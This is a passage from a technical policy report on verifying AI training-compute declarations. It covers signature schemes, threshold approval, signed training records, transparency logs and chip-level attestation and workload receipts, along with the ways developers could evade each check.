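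Anyone can verify the signature with the public keys of the authority and both parties. A reader learns that the two parties satisfy the rule but doesn't learn their attributes, so a company could keep its ownership structure confidential. All reports by one auditor carry the same public key, which works as a pseudonym.

The authority fixes the rule at the start, and changing it requires replacing everyone's keys. *Updatable Policy-Compliant Signatures* (2024) presents ways to change the rule without replacing the keys. If the signer works alone, the only known method for general rules relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, which is still far from practical use. The alternatives require the signer and the recipient to exchange messages, after every rule change in one version and only once in another.

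| Scheme | What the recipient learns | Who can identify the signer | Who chooses the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named certificate | The signer's name and licence | Anyone | The recipient |
| Group signature | Some member of the group signed | The opener | The group manager, by admitting members |
| Attribute-based signature | One person who satisfies the rule signed | Nobody, in the basic scheme | The signer, though the recipient can reject a weak rule |
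| Policy-compliant signature | Both public keys, and that the pair satisfies the rule | Anyone who knows whose public key it is | The authority, at setup |

The named certificate looks like the best choice for the auditor's signature on a compute declaration, because the regulator wants to know who she is and can check her employer in its own records without new cryptography.

### Revoking keys

A revocation list works only if the recipient can see which key made the signature. Named certificates and policy-compliant signatures show this, while group and attribute-based signatures hide it.

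A common remedy is to let keys expire quickly. The authority could issue the attribute "licensed auditor, first quarter of 2027", and the regulator's rule would require the attribute for the current quarter. A thief could then use a stolen key for at most three months. Alternatively, the signer could prove in zero knowledge that her hidden key is not on the revocation list, but this makes signing slower.

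Neither remedy helps if the master key is stolen. The thief could issue himself a key with any attributes he liked, and if the scheme is untraceable, the regulator could not tell his signatures from those of real auditors.

Revocation also does not settle whether older signatures remain valid. An auditor who lost her licence yesterday could sign a declaration today and backdate it to last year. The regulator therefore cannot rely on the date in the text. It needs its own record of when the declaration arrived, or a timestamp from an independent service.

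### Lent keys and traceable signatures

An auditor could also give her key to the developer and let it countersign its own declarations, and anonymity makes this safer for her. Holders of policy-based keys can lend them too, and Xu and colleagues considered several remedies. Writing the holder's name into the policy does not help, because the signature hides the policy and the name with it. Linking all of a person's keys, so that lending one means lending them all, discourages lending but does not prevent it. Xu and colleagues' traceable version instead puts the signer's encrypted identity into every signature, an idea taken from group signatures.

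The authority in that design generates the user's whole signing key, so it could sign in her name. In *Traceable Policy-Based Signatures with Delegation*, Afia and AlTawy fix this by giving each user two keys. The authority issues the policy key, while the identity key contains a secret that the user generates herself and never reveals, even to the tracing authority that certifies the key. When the tracing authority traces a signature, it also produces a proof that anyone can check, so it cannot frame an innocent user. A regulator that wants to fine an auditor would need such a proof, because otherwise the auditor could blame the tracing authority.

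She could still claim that somebody stole her keys, because tracing identifies a key's owner, who may not be the person who used it.

Storing the key in hardware makes that excuse less plausible. A smart card can generate a key internally and sign with it without releasing it, so the key is hard to copy, and the auditor will notice if the card is missing. But she can still hand over the card with its PIN, or malware on her laptop can show her one declaration and send the card another to sign. A fingerprint reader makes the card harder to lend but doesn't ensure that she reads what she signs.

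### Joint approval before a training run

Every scheme described so far relies on a single signer. Requiring several signers would protect against one who is dishonest or careless. Ansari's taxonomy of 20 hardware-level mechanisms for governing AI includes a proposal under which a large training run can start only after several parties have signed. Some versions require every party to sign, and another requires all or a majority of a set of governments. Ansari compares the idea to the two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons.

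The parties would sign a plan instead of a report. The plan could tie their approval to one run by stating the expected compute and including a commitment to the model specification, the dataset and the initial weights. It would also need an expiry date, or the developer could reuse an old approval.

The parties can sign in two ways. In the first, each uses an ordinary key and the recipient counts the valid signatures. In the second, they produce a single threshold signature under one public key, whose secret key they hold in shares. Suppose any three of five holders should be able to sign. The secret key *sk* then becomes the constant term of a random quadratic polynomial:

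f(x) = sk + ax + bx²

Holder 1 receives the share f(1), holder 2 receives f(2), and so on. All calculations are modulo a large prime. Three points determine a quadratic, so three shares determine *sk*, while two shares are consistent with every possible value of it. For holders 1, 2 and 3:

sk = 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3)

The holders never have to put the key together. In the widely used BLS scheme, a signature on message *m* is H(m)^sk, where H turns the message into an element of an algebraic group. Each holder *i* computes a partial signature σᵢ = H(m)^f(i), and anyone can combine three of them:

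σ = σ₁³ × σ₂⁻³ × σ₃ = H(m)^(3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3)) = H(m)^sk

Anyone who created the polynomial alone would know *sk*. To avoid this, each holder can contribute a random polynomial and add up the shares they receive, so that nobody knows the combined polynomial.

The resulting signature shows that at least three holders took part, but not which ones. That is a disadvantage when approving a training run, since treaty partners would want to know who agreed. Separate signatures also make it easier to replace a holder, because recipients only need to replace one public key. With a threshold key, the current holders can deal new shares of the same *sk*, but any three people who kept their old shares could still sign. Five ordinary signatures are so small that combining them hardly seems worthwhile, unless the device that checks them can store only one key.

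### How safe is three out of five?

Three holders who collude can approve a run that the other two would reject. Three holders who refuse can block a run, because only two are left. If an attacker compromises each key independently with probability 10%, the chance that he obtains at least three is:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

He can therefore forge an approval in about 0.9% of cases, compared with 10% if there were only one key. The table covers other thresholds. Its last column assumes that each holder has an independent 10% chance of refusing or failing to answer.

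| Signatures required out of five | Chance of a forged approval | Chance of a blocked approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring all five signatures makes forgery very unlikely, but one absent holder can then stop a run. A threshold of three balances the two risks only because both probabilities are 10%. Treaty parties who cared more about preventing unauthorised runs than about avoiding delays to legitimate ones would choose a threshold of four.

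These figures assume that the holders are independent of one another, which is doubtful. They may store their keys in the same model of security device, so one flaw could expose all of them. They may also hire the same contractor or depend on the same government. Suppose each key still has a 10% risk of exposure, but this includes a 2% chance of a shared failure that exposes all five, with the keys otherwise failing independently. The chance of forgery then rises from 0.9% to about 2.5%. If the keys always failed together, it would be 10%, and the extra signatures would add no protection. Refusals to sign can also be linked, for example if three of the five holders are allied governments that want to slow down a rival.

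### How ready is joint approval?

Ansari rates joint approval "speculative", the lowest of four levels of readiness, and reports that nobody has built a prototype. The rating reflects Ansari's own reading of the published literature, not a survey of experts. Ansari thinks joint approval would be useful mainly in a multilateral treaty and would have little use in domestic regulation.

Ansari's open questions are partly technical and partly political. Someone has to design the key management, including how holders generate, store and replace their keys. The system also needs a rule for signatories who do not respond. Treating silence as refusal lets a holder veto a run without giving a reason, while treating it as consent lets an attacker win approval by knocking holders offline. Approval also takes time, and the delays could add up if a 68-day run needed new approval after every crash, so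 a single approval would probably have to cover restarts.

Choosing the signatories may be the hardest part. Rival developers know most about training runs, but they would gain from blocking one another. Ansari warns more generally that established AI companies could capture central control over compute, and that states will resist any system that lets one country decide. A three-of-five rule gives one government sole control if it can instruct three of the holders.

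Joint approval also needs a way to stop a run that lacks it. A signature cannot prevent a developer from switching on its chips, so the data centre's software or the chips would have to check for approval and block the run if it is missing. A developer that controls its own data centre could remove a software check, and hardware that resists such tampering is still at the research stage.

### What possession of a key cannot show

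These schemes, like ordinary signatures, show that someone used a suitable key, but not who used it. They also cannot show that the signer is independent or signed freely.

A signing policy can test a signer's independence only through the attributes that an authority records. The attribute "not employed by company X" excludes people on the payroll but not an auditor who owns shares in the company, hopes for a job there or earns most of her fees from it. An authority could add attributes for shareholdings and fees, but it would have to collect the data and keep it current, and it could not record an informal promise.

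Coercion is harder to address, because a signature made under threat verifies like any other. Storing the key in hardware does not help an auditor whose manager stands next to her while she enters her PIN. Tracing the signature could even harm her, since it would lead the regulator to her and not to the person who threatened her. Joint approval offers more protection, especially if the holders are in different countries, because someone would have to threaten three people instead of one. A waiting period between approval and the start of training would also give a coerced holder time to withdraw her signature, if she is out of danger before it ends.

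## Signed records from a training platform

An auditor who countersigns a declaration usually relies on the developer's own files for information about the training run. The platform that runs the job is a better source, because it can record the inputs, settings and outputs during training. In *AIBoMGen*, Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) built an open-source prototype of such a platform. Their platform holds the signing key and issues a signed record for every job, whether or not the developer wants one.

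The record is an AI bill of materials, or AIBOM, which lists the dataset, base model, settings and software environment behind a trained model. Software companies already use bills of materials to list the components of a program. Developers now mostly describe their models in "model cards", which they write by hand and which outsiders cannot check.

### One job from submission to verification

A job on AIBoMGen goes through six steps:

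1. The developer uploads a model, a dataset and settings, such as the number of passes through the data, over a restricted web interface.
2. A scheduler assigns the job to a worker machine, which downloads the files and trains the model inside a container, an isolated software environment with few privileges.
3. During training, the worker records the settings, the container image, the use of resources and the training metrics.
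4. When training ends, the worker computes the SHA-256 hash of every input and output file.
5. It writes the hashes into an attestation, a statement about what it ran, and signs this with the platform's key. The attestation follows in-toto, an existing framework for recording how software was made.
6. It generates the AIBOM, which refers to the attestation, signs that too, and uploads everything to storage that only the platform can write to.

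Anyone with the platform's public key can then check the record in four ways. The fullest check covers the format of the AIBOM, its signature and the attestation behind it. A second covers the attestation alone. A third compares the hash of a single file, such as the dataset, with the recorded hash. The last fetches all the job's files from storage and compares every hash, so it would detect changes made to the trained model after the run.

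A platform could easily add a compute figure to the record, although Vandendriessche and colleagues did not design the record for compute declarations. The platform assigned the chips and timed the job, so it has the values for the hardware method without asking the developer. It also holds the model and the dataset, so it can count parameters and tokens for the architecture method. Comparing the two methods is a weak check when the developer supplies both sets of inputs, but here the platform would measure them itself.

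### What the tests measured

Vandendriessche and colleagues timed jobs of different lengths on one computer with an Nvidia RTX 3060, a consumer graphics card. Training took 13 seconds for 5 passes through the data and 231 seconds for 100. Generating the AIBOM took between 0.35 and 0.39 seconds regardless of the job's length. This step made up about 3% of the shortest job and less than 0.2% of the longest. The AIBOM file was also small compared with the dataset and the model.

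These tests were far smaller than the sample run on 16,384 chips, and larger files take longer to hash. The hashing time would probably still be tolerable for a run that lasts 68 days. At four bytes per token, 15.6 trillion tokens fill about 62 terabytes, which a single process could hash in 17 hours at one gigabyte per second. Many machines could also share the work.

Vandendriessche and colleagues report that the platform reliably detects unauthorised changes to any recorded file. They assess wider threats by reasoning through possible attacks and defences. An attacker who escaped from the container could corrupt the training process, so they suggest stronger isolation. An attacker could also sign false records by stealing the platform's key, which they suggest keeping in dedicated hardware. They describe the system as a proof of concept and advise against using it in production.

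The prototype signs everything with a single key pair. For a production version, the paper suggests letting each approved organisation control its own signing key and register the public key with the platform. That might suit companies that want to protect their models from tampering, but it would be a mistake for compute declarations because it would give the developer control of the signing key.

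### Why developers cannot run their own code

AIBoMGen accepts only training workflows that its operators have approved in advance, so developers cannot submit their own training scripts. The approved workflows currently cover classification and regression on images or tables, using Google's TensorFlow framework.

The restriction protects the record because the worker that trains the model also hashes the files and signs the attestation. A developer who could run arbitrary code on the worker might skip the recording step or falsify the result. Model files can also carry code. For example, the Keras format used with TensorFlow allows a "Lambda layer", which can execute commands when the worker loads the model, so the platform uses a safe loading mode. Vandendriessche and colleagues concede that this may not stop every malicious file.

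Frontier developers write their own training code and change it often, so they would find the restriction hard to accept. The operators would have to vet each new version or isolate the developer's code from the part of the system that signs. Vandendriessche and colleagues propose that enclaves, which are protected areas inside a processor, could later provide this isolation.

The platform must also be independent of the developer. Vandendriessche and colleagues imagine a government consumer-protection agency backing it. A developer that trains in its own data centre would run both the platform and the job, so the platform's signature would be little better than the developer's own.

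### Which key may sign which step

AIBoMGen records only the training step. A compute declaration also depends on other steps, such as preparing the data and adding up the total, which different parties may carry out. *in-toto* (Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues, 2019) presents a framework for linking such steps in software production, where one team writes the code, another compiles it and a third packages it.

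The person in charge, called the project owner, writes and signs a *layout*. It lists the steps and, for each one, the public keys that may sign for it, the number of signers required, the command they should run, and rules about the files that go in and come out. Whoever performs a step then signs a *link*, which contains the hashes of the files used and the files produced. A regulator could write this layout for a training run:

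| Step | Who may sign | Files that must match an earlier step | Files produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Developer's data team | None | Dataset |
| Initialise | Platform | None | Starting weights |
| Train | Platform | Dataset from "prepare", weights from "initialise" | Trained model, job log |
| Declare | Developer and auditor (both required) | Job log from "train" | Declaration |

Someone who receives the declaration checks it in this order:

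1. She checks the regulator's signature on the layout and its expiry date.
2. For each step, she discards links with invalid signatures or unlisted keys, and checks that enough links remain.
3. She compares hashes between steps. For example, the dataset that went into "train" must have the same hash as the one that came out of "prepare".
4. She runs any "inspections" in the layout. These are commands that she executes herself, such as one that recalculates the total from the job log.

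This exposes the false figure in the sample declaration. If the developer changes 68 days to 17 in the job log, the log's hash no longer matches the one the platform signed. If the developer changes only the declaration, the inspection gives a different total from the declared one. The inspection requires the log itself, which the developer may want to keep secret.

In-toto's limit on who can sign is what Mittal and Thakkar call mediation, because it works only if the recipient checks the links against the layout. Someone other than the developer also has to write the layout, because whoever writes it decides whose keys are accepted. The regulator withdraws a key by publishing a new layout without it.

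Torres-Arias and colleagues compared three deployments of in-toto with past attacks on software supply chains and found that the deployments could have addressed 83% to 100% of the attacks. The result is less informative about a dishonest developer, because in-toto is built to stop tampering between steps, and anyone who holds enough keys for a step can forge its link. Torres-Arias and colleagues treat a rogue signer as equivalent to a stolen key. The damage is limited to that step and whatever later steps take from it, so a developer that holds only the "prepare" key can lie about the data but not about the length of the run.

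Requiring more signatures on a step makes forgery harder. The framework's current documentation, in-toto's *Metadata Model*, requires the signers to be distinct, so one key holder cannot sign twice, but two key holders could still work for the same company.

### When the producer signs its own claims

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project hosted by the standards body OASIS, recommends a "claimant model" in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025). The producer of a model signs claims about it, and each recipient decides which producers to trust. Every claim ends with the words "as attested by identity A". A claim can cover the integrity of the files, the process and inputs that produced them, or another property, such as a test score.

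The producer hashes every file of the model, lists the hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest. The recipient hashes her own copies of the files and compares the results with the manifest. CoSAI advises producers to sign as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter the model before publication, and to sign again when they publish it. Part of the scheme is already in use. CoSAI reports that Nvidia has signed every model in its NGC catalogue since March 2025.

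Manifests protect a recipient from anyone who tampers with the model after the producer signs it, but they offer less protection against the producer itself. If a claim turns out to be false, CoSAI's remedy is for recipients to trust that producer less in future. This may work where customers can test a model and switch to another developer, but a regulator cannot switch, and it has no test that reveals how many chips trained a model.

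*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif 2026), an individual draft that expired in October 2026 without becoming a standard, proposes that providers sign a Merkle root over all their training documents. The signed record also includes a field, set to "true", stating that all the data are licensed. The hashes commit the provider to the documents, but the format provides no way to check the licences, so the signature adds little support for the licensing claim.

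### How a transparency log works

A signed record helps only those who receive it, and the developer can send different records to different people, or replace an old one and deny that it existed. A transparency log addresses this by keeping signed statements in a public list. The operator can add entries to this list but cannot remove them unnoticed.

The best-known example covers the certificates behind secure websites. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* describes a log that stores each certificate as a leaf of a Merkle tree. The log returns a signed timestamp for each entry it accepts and publishes signed roots of the tree as it grows.

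Suppose a log holds seven compute declarations, whose hashes are a, b, c, d, e, f and j. Leaving aside a prefix that distinguishes single entries from pairs, the tree is:

g = H(a ∥ b), h = H(c ∥ d), i = H(e ∥ f)

k = H(g ∥ h), l = H(i ∥ j)

root = H(k ∥ l)

An *inclusion proof* shows that a declaration is in the log. It consists of the neighbouring hashes on the path to the root, as in any Merkle tree. For the fourth declaration these are c, g and l.

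A *consistency proof* shows that the log has only grown. When the log held four declarations, its root was k. To prove that the seven-entry tree still contains those four in the same order, the log supplies l. The checker combines her saved root k with l and compares the result with the new root. If the log had altered or deleted one of the first four declarations, the new tree would have a different hash in place of k, and the check would fail.

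An older tree's root is not always a node in the newer tree. When the log had three entries, its root was H(g ∥ c), and the proof consists of c, d, g and l. The checker first rebuilds the old root from g and c, then uses all four values to rebuild the new one. Consistency proofs stay short in large logs, with at most 21 hashes for a million entries.

### Contradictory and backdated declarations

Suppose the developer sends the European Commission the declaration of 17 days and sends a treaty partner the accurate one of 68 days. Both signatures verify, and neither recipient has reason to suspect that another version exists. If both recipients require proof that the declaration they received is in the same public log, the log will contain both versions, each with the developer's signature.

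*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) generalises such logs to signed statements of any kind. Each statement has a subject, such as a model, so that readers can find every statement about that subject. However, the issuer chooses the subject's name, so a developer could file its two declarations under different names. A regulator could prevent this by assigning the names itself. Issuers may also encrypt their statements, in which case a reader may see that there are two declarations but not whether they disagree.

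Two figures can differ without either being a lie, because a provider may notify the Commission of a forecast before training and correct it afterwards. The log shows which figure came first, but someone still has to judge whether the explanation for the change is plausible.

Backdating is easier to detect. Suppose a developer should have notified the Commission in March 2027 but writes the notification only when investigators contact it in June, and dates it 10 March. The log adds the document after all the entries from March, April and May, so its position shows that it was added late. Inserting it among the March entries would change the March root, and anyone who had saved that root would notice. The same check would expose the auditor who lost her licence and signed a declaration with last year's date.

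The log shows only that a document existed by a certain time. A developer could write a declaration in March and register it in June, and the log gives no independent evidence of when the training took place.

A dishonest operator could also keep two logs, one with the notification and one without, and show each to a different audience. Every proof would be valid within its own tree, so Laurie and colleagues say users have to treat the log as a trusted third party. Regulators could depend less on that trust by exchanging the signed roots they receive. Two different signed roots for the same number of entries would prove that the operator had cheated.

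### False entries and mislabelled data

The declaration of 17 days would get the same timestamp and valid proofs as the honest one. A log can reject statements that fail its registration policy, but in Birkholz and colleagues' design the policy is based on the issuer's identity and other attached information, and the log does not inspect the statement itself.

Certificate logs do not prevent false certificates either, but they help website owners detect them. An owner knows which certificates she requested and can watch the log for others. Compute declarations have no obvious equivalent of the website owner, because the people who know the true number of chips mostly work for the developer. A cloud company could watch for declarations about jobs in its own data centres, and a chip supplier might notice an implausibly low count. Undeclared runs would not appear in the log.

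An honest platform's signature prevents some false declarations but not all. Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge that poisoned or biased data in a valid format would pass their checks, because the platform does not assess the quality of data or the intent behind them. A developer could also mislabel data, for example by generating training text with a large model and uploading it as "text collected from the web". The platform would hash the file correctly and sign the hash along with the false label. Under the Commission's guidelines, the compute used to generate text that is not publicly accessible counts towards the total, but the platform would have no record of it because the text was generated elsewhere.

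A developer could hide part of the training in the same way. It could train for 51 days in its own data centre, upload the half-finished model as the "base model", and run the last 17 days on the platform. The platform would truthfully record 17 days and 9.5 × 10^24 operations, just under the European threshold. Even a cryptographic proof that those 17 days took place as recorded would not reveal the earlier training. The example layout would catch this, because it requires the platform to create the starting weights. But many legitimate jobs begin from an existing model, and a layout that permitted them would have to require a signed record of the earlier training. Without one, the regulator would again have to rely on the developer's word.

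### The case for recording statements that may be false

Defenders of transparency logs accept that some false statements will be logged. Birkholz and colleagues write that transparency "does not prevent dishonest or compromised Issuers, but it holds them accountable". They want to prevent people who make authoritative statements from destroying the evidence when it becomes inconvenient.

Suppose an employee later gives investigators a copy of the mislabelled dataset and messages showing that a model generated it. If the platform signed a hash of the training file on the day of the run, investigators can hash the copy and find the same value, which would counter any claim that the company had trained on a different file. The signed record also shows how the company described the file at the time, so the company cannot say that somebody later changed a correct label. This evidence could matter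 a good deal in a case about misleading information.

CoSAI reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about liability. It claims in its guidance that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability in case of failures", but offers no legal argument. A signature may help a producer show that somebody else altered a model after its release and made it harmful. But if the harm comes from the model the producer signed, or from a false claim in the signed record, the signature links the producer more closely to that model or claim.

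The benefit for investigators also depends on whether the underlying files still exist. A log may store only the hash of a dataset, and nobody can recover the dataset from the hash. If a company deleted its training data after the run, investigators would have a valid signature but no data to check against the hash. A regulator that wanted to use these records in court would also have to require developers to keep the data or deposit a copy with someone else.

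## Chips that sign their own workload records

The largest AI developers run their own data centres, so their biggest training runs often have no independent platform to sign the record. Several research groups have proposed that the chips sign it instead. Cold War scientists faced a similar problem with instruments for detecting nuclear tests.

Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories in the U.S., worked on monitoring stations that one country would place on another's soil to detect underground explosions. The monitoring country had to know that the seismic data came from its own instruments and that the host had not altered them. The host wanted to read everything the station transmitted, in case the data included military secrets. Signing the data, unlike encrypting them, left them readable to the host. With public-key signatures, the host and third countries could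 also check each message without being able to forge one.

The host still controlled the ground around the station, though, and a signature is worthless if someone can reach the key or feed the instruments false data. The scheme's security therefore depended on the sensor and its enclosure, so the designers sealed the key and the instruments together in a container that would detect tampering.

A chip that signs records of its own work needs the same protection as the seismometers, but under worse conditions. The monitoring country supplied the seismometers, whereas an AI chip comes from a commercial manufacturer, belongs to the developer whose declaration is in doubt, and does the work it reports on.

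### How a chip attests to its software

Many chips can already sign a statement about the software they started with, which engineers call hardware attestation. The details vary between manufacturers, but the process usually has five steps:

1. At the factory, the manufacturer puts a secret key in the chip and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the chip starts, a small piece of hardware and permanent code, the root of trust, checks the manufacturer's signature on the first piece of software and refuses to run it if the signature is invalid. That software checks the next piece, and so on. This is secure boot.
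3. The chip hashes each piece of software before running it and adds the hash to a running measurement.
4. The verifier, who could be a regulator or a treaty partner, sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs a report that contains the measurement and the number.
5. The verifier checks the certificate and the signature, then compares the measurement with the value that approved software should produce.

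The chip updates the measurement *M* with the hash function H:

M_new = H( M_old ∥ H(software) )

The final value changes if any piece of software is missing, altered or out of order. The random number stops a developer from sending an old report made when the chip was running approved software.

The report identifies the software but does not count operations or describe the job. The approved software has to keep and sign a record of the training run itself. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how the company EQTY Lab does this. Keys in the server's processors sign both a record of the initial software and a temporary key. The temporary key then signs all the code and data the developer loads for training. An auditor who receives the full logs can check them against the signatures, but the logs contain the developer's trade secrets.

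AIBoMGen's platform issues a record for every job, but a developer that owns its chips can start them with other software and produce no record. Petrie and Aarne point out that attestation makes false records harder to create but does not stop anyone from doing this.

### A separate processor inside a sealed box

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose adding a second processor to supervise the AI chip. Their design, flexHEG for short, develops an idea by David Dalrymple, one of the co-authors. It has two main parts:

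- The *guarantee processor* sits between the AI chip and everything outside it. It can read the data and instructions that go in and out, as well as some of the chip's internal state, and it signs statements about them.
- The *secure enclosure* surrounds both processors and the chip's memory. If someone tries to open it, the enclosure wipes the signing key.

A separate guarantee processor is easier to trust than the AI chip itself, which is complex, secret and built for speed. The guarantee processor can be small and relatively slow, and its designers can publish the plans. Rival states could then scan randomly chosen processors and compare them with the published design. Petrie and Aarne also suggest fitting processors from three manufacturers in each box and accepting any result that two of them agree on.

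The guarantee processor could find out what the AI chip is doing by reading the chip's built-in counters, examining the instructions sent to it, or measuring its power use. In the most ambitious version, the developer's software declares every operation as it happens, and the guarantee processor repeats a random sample to see whether the results match. The guarantee processor could be much slower than the AI chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest about 1/192 of the computing power of an Nvidia Blackwell chip, enough to check one of that chip's 192 computing units.

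Storing all these declarations would be harder. Petrie and Aarne estimate that each AI chip would generate about 10 kilobytes of data per second. At that rate, the sample cluster of 16,384 chips would produce about 960 terabytes in 68 days, so the processors would have to summarise the records continuously.

In Mittal and Thakkar's terms, flexHEG is a form of mediation. The key could sign anything, but the guarantee processor's firmware controls what it signs, so anyone who can replace the firmware can change the signing policy. Petrie and Aarne propose that the processor accept an update only if at least *k* of *n* chosen parties have signed it. Changing a number within an agreed range could require fewer signatures than replacing the whole system. If the processor only signs records and does not enforce limits, developers could decide for themselves when to update, because each signed statement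 would show which version of the rules it followed.

### Adding up workload receipts

The guarantee processors record a training run in workload receipts. Each receipt is a signed record of a calculation's inputs, outputs and number of operations. Suppose three devices contributed 2 × 10^20, 3 × 10^20 and 4 × 10^20 operations to the same intermediate result. A guarantee processor can check their receipts and sign a new one for the total of 9 × 10^20, or one showing only that the total is below 10^21.

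The final receipt for the sample run could state that the model took between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. This would show that the model is above the European threshold and below the American one without revealing the exact figure. The European Commission would still want an estimate to two significant figures, but a treaty partner might accept the range.

Adding up the chips' operations can count the same work twice, because chips in a cluster constantly exchange results. Petrie and Aarne give an example in which one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second, which performs 1,000 more and sends its own result back. If each message carried only a running total, the first chip would add the incoming 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, although the two chips had performed only 3,000 operations between them.

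They avoid this by giving every chip its own entry in a list:

1. Each chip restarts with an empty memory, a new session number and a count of zero.
2. Whenever a chip sends data, its guarantee processor attaches the complete list of chips whose work could have influenced the data, with a count for each.
3. The receiving processor adds any chips that are missing from its own list. For chips already on the list, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

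In the example, the second chip sends back a list with 2,000 for the first chip and 1,000 for itself. The first chip's processor already has the entry of 2,000, so it adds only the 1,000 and gets the correct total. Each entry takes less than 30 bytes. A full list for the sample cluster would take up about half a megabyte, which is tiny compared with the data the chips already exchange.

The resulting total is an upper limit because it covers all the operations that could have affected the model, including any evaluations the developer ran on the same chips between training steps. The Commission excludes evaluations from training compute, so a developer close to the threshold might have to explain why the total on its receipt is higher than the one in its declaration.

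### Data from outside the system

Receipts have the same weakness as a training platform's records. If a developer loads a partly trained model or machine-generated text that it made elsewhere, neither includes the compute used to make it.

Petrie and Aarne deal with this by having the guarantee processor log the hash and size of everything that arrives from outside. For each item, the developer must then either have an auditor inspect the data with that hash and certify that people produced it, or prove that the data existed some months earlier, for example by showing that the hash appears in an old entry of a public log.

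A developer can still build on an earlier run, but the delay makes this slow. In Petrie and Aarne's example, the system stops every run at 10^26 operations and accepts outside data only after three months. A developer would need ten runs in a row and more than two years of waiting to reach 10^27.

The auditor's certificate is the weaker of the two checks because she has to tell human text from machine text in collections of trillions of words and can read only a small sample. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that hidden compute in the input data is still an open problem, but they expect researchers to solve it.

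### Certificates from the AI chip's own software

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, include signed chip records in a larger scheme for checking treaties between rival states. The scheme has six layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own:

- security features built into the AI chips
- network taps, which record data passing between the chips
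- analogue sensors, such as power meters
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

In Baker and colleagues' first layer, the AI chip's own system software produces the workload record, which they call a workload certificate. Secure boot ensures that the chip runs the approved software. They place flexHEG among the network taps instead, because its guarantee processor is separate from the AI chip.

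The developer labels each job as training or inference and states where in memory the model and the data will be. The system software compares these declarations with the code and with what happens in memory. It can then sign a certificate that links the finished model to the code and data used to produce it, or sign a log that the verifier examines later inside a protected system.

The software can't simply treat whatever leaves the cluster as the trained model. A developer could disguise the model as harmless data, and Baker and colleagues list detecting such disguises as an unsolved technical problem.

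A certificate is no use if the developer deletes it. Baker and colleagues suggest a counter in permanent storage that goes up by one with every certificate. If the counter stands at 50 and the developer hands over 49 certificates, the verifier knows one is missing. Chips could also restrict their functions until the verifier confirms it has received their latest certificates.

This approach gives the closest view of the computation and needs no additional device. But the chip that runs the job also checks it, so a security flaw in the chip can make the evidence unreliable, and some flaws can't be fixed without replacing the chip. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Replacing faulty guarantee processors would presumably be much cheaper.

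### What exists and what needs development

The basic parts are already on the market. Nvidia sells AI chips with secure boot, attestation and Confidential Computing, which runs programs in a protected enclave whose contents the machine's owner cannot read. The UK AI Security Institute has used such technology in a pilot with the AI developer Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to test a model confidentially. In April 2025, however, Petrie and Aarne found that Nvidia's early version worked on only one server at a time, while a frontier training run needs thousands. Nvidia also did not claim that this version could withstand sophisticated physical tampering.

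The H100 already has counters for the operations it performs. Ansari considers them the cheapest way to meter computation but also the easiest to manipulate, because Nvidia built them for debugging. Ansari would use them where companies cooperate with a domestic regulator, and guarantee processors where the stakes are higher. In April 2026, Ansari still placed on-chip metering in the second-lowest readiness category, for plausible ideas without a working prototype. However, Petrie and Aarne report that a flexHEG prototype can measure power use.

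The table combines these findings with Petrie and Aarne's estimates of the remaining work, which date from April 2025.

| Part | State of development |
|---|---|
| Secure boot and attestation | On sale |
| Operation counters | In the H100; adaptable for domestic regulation where companies cooperate, but easy to manipulate |
| Signed record of a training job | Limited open-source version since 2023 |
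| Tamper-evident enclosure for AI servers | 2 to 10 person-years to adapt existing methods |
| Open-source guarantee processor | 10 to 40 person-years |
| Language and tools for recording operations | About 24 person-years |
| Automatic checks on the records | 4 person-years for basic checks, 10 or more for advanced ones |

Petrie and Aarne estimated that a major outside effort would cost $10 million to $100 million, which is small compared with the price of a large data centre. Time is the greater obstacle. They wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, but estimated that even a version added to existing machines would take two to four years if all went well. If manufacturers had to build the parts into new chips, it would be 3.7 to 7.9 years before those chips replaced older ones in frontier development.

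The system would also use some of the cluster's capacity. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all traffic on an H100's fast links to other chips would take the equivalent of about 3% of its computing power, and encrypting all traffic to its memory about 11%. Ansari notes that nobody has published a measurement of how much a cluster would slow down if all its data had to pass through guarantee processors.

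Baker and colleagues think the security features of current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to withstand attacks by a state. Chip makers rarely invite leading outside laboratories to attack their products, and security measures often reduce speed. Another problem between rival powers is that one side's companies may have designed and manufactured the chips. Baker and colleagues suggest transferring the right to approve firmware from the manufacturer to a verifier that both sides accept. Inspectors could also take sample chips apart layer by layer to look for hidden circuits.

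### Accounting for every chip-hour

Receipts show what a developer did with some of its chip time. To show that it did not also train an undeclared model, the developer has to account for the rest. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes this as keeping a registry of everything the chips do, letting a verifier check it, and showing that too few chip-hours are left unaccounted for to allow a violation.

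Suppose a developer declares 20,000 H100 chips and accounts for a period of 30 days. The chips supply:

20,000 × 30 × 24 = 14,400,000 chip-hours

Verified receipts cover 13.9 million of these, including time when the chips stood idle. That leaves 500,000 chip-hours unexplained. Even if the chips ran at the peak rate from the Commission's worked example for that whole time, they could have performed no more than:

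500,000 × 3,600 × (989 × 10^12) ≈ 1.8 × 10^24 operations

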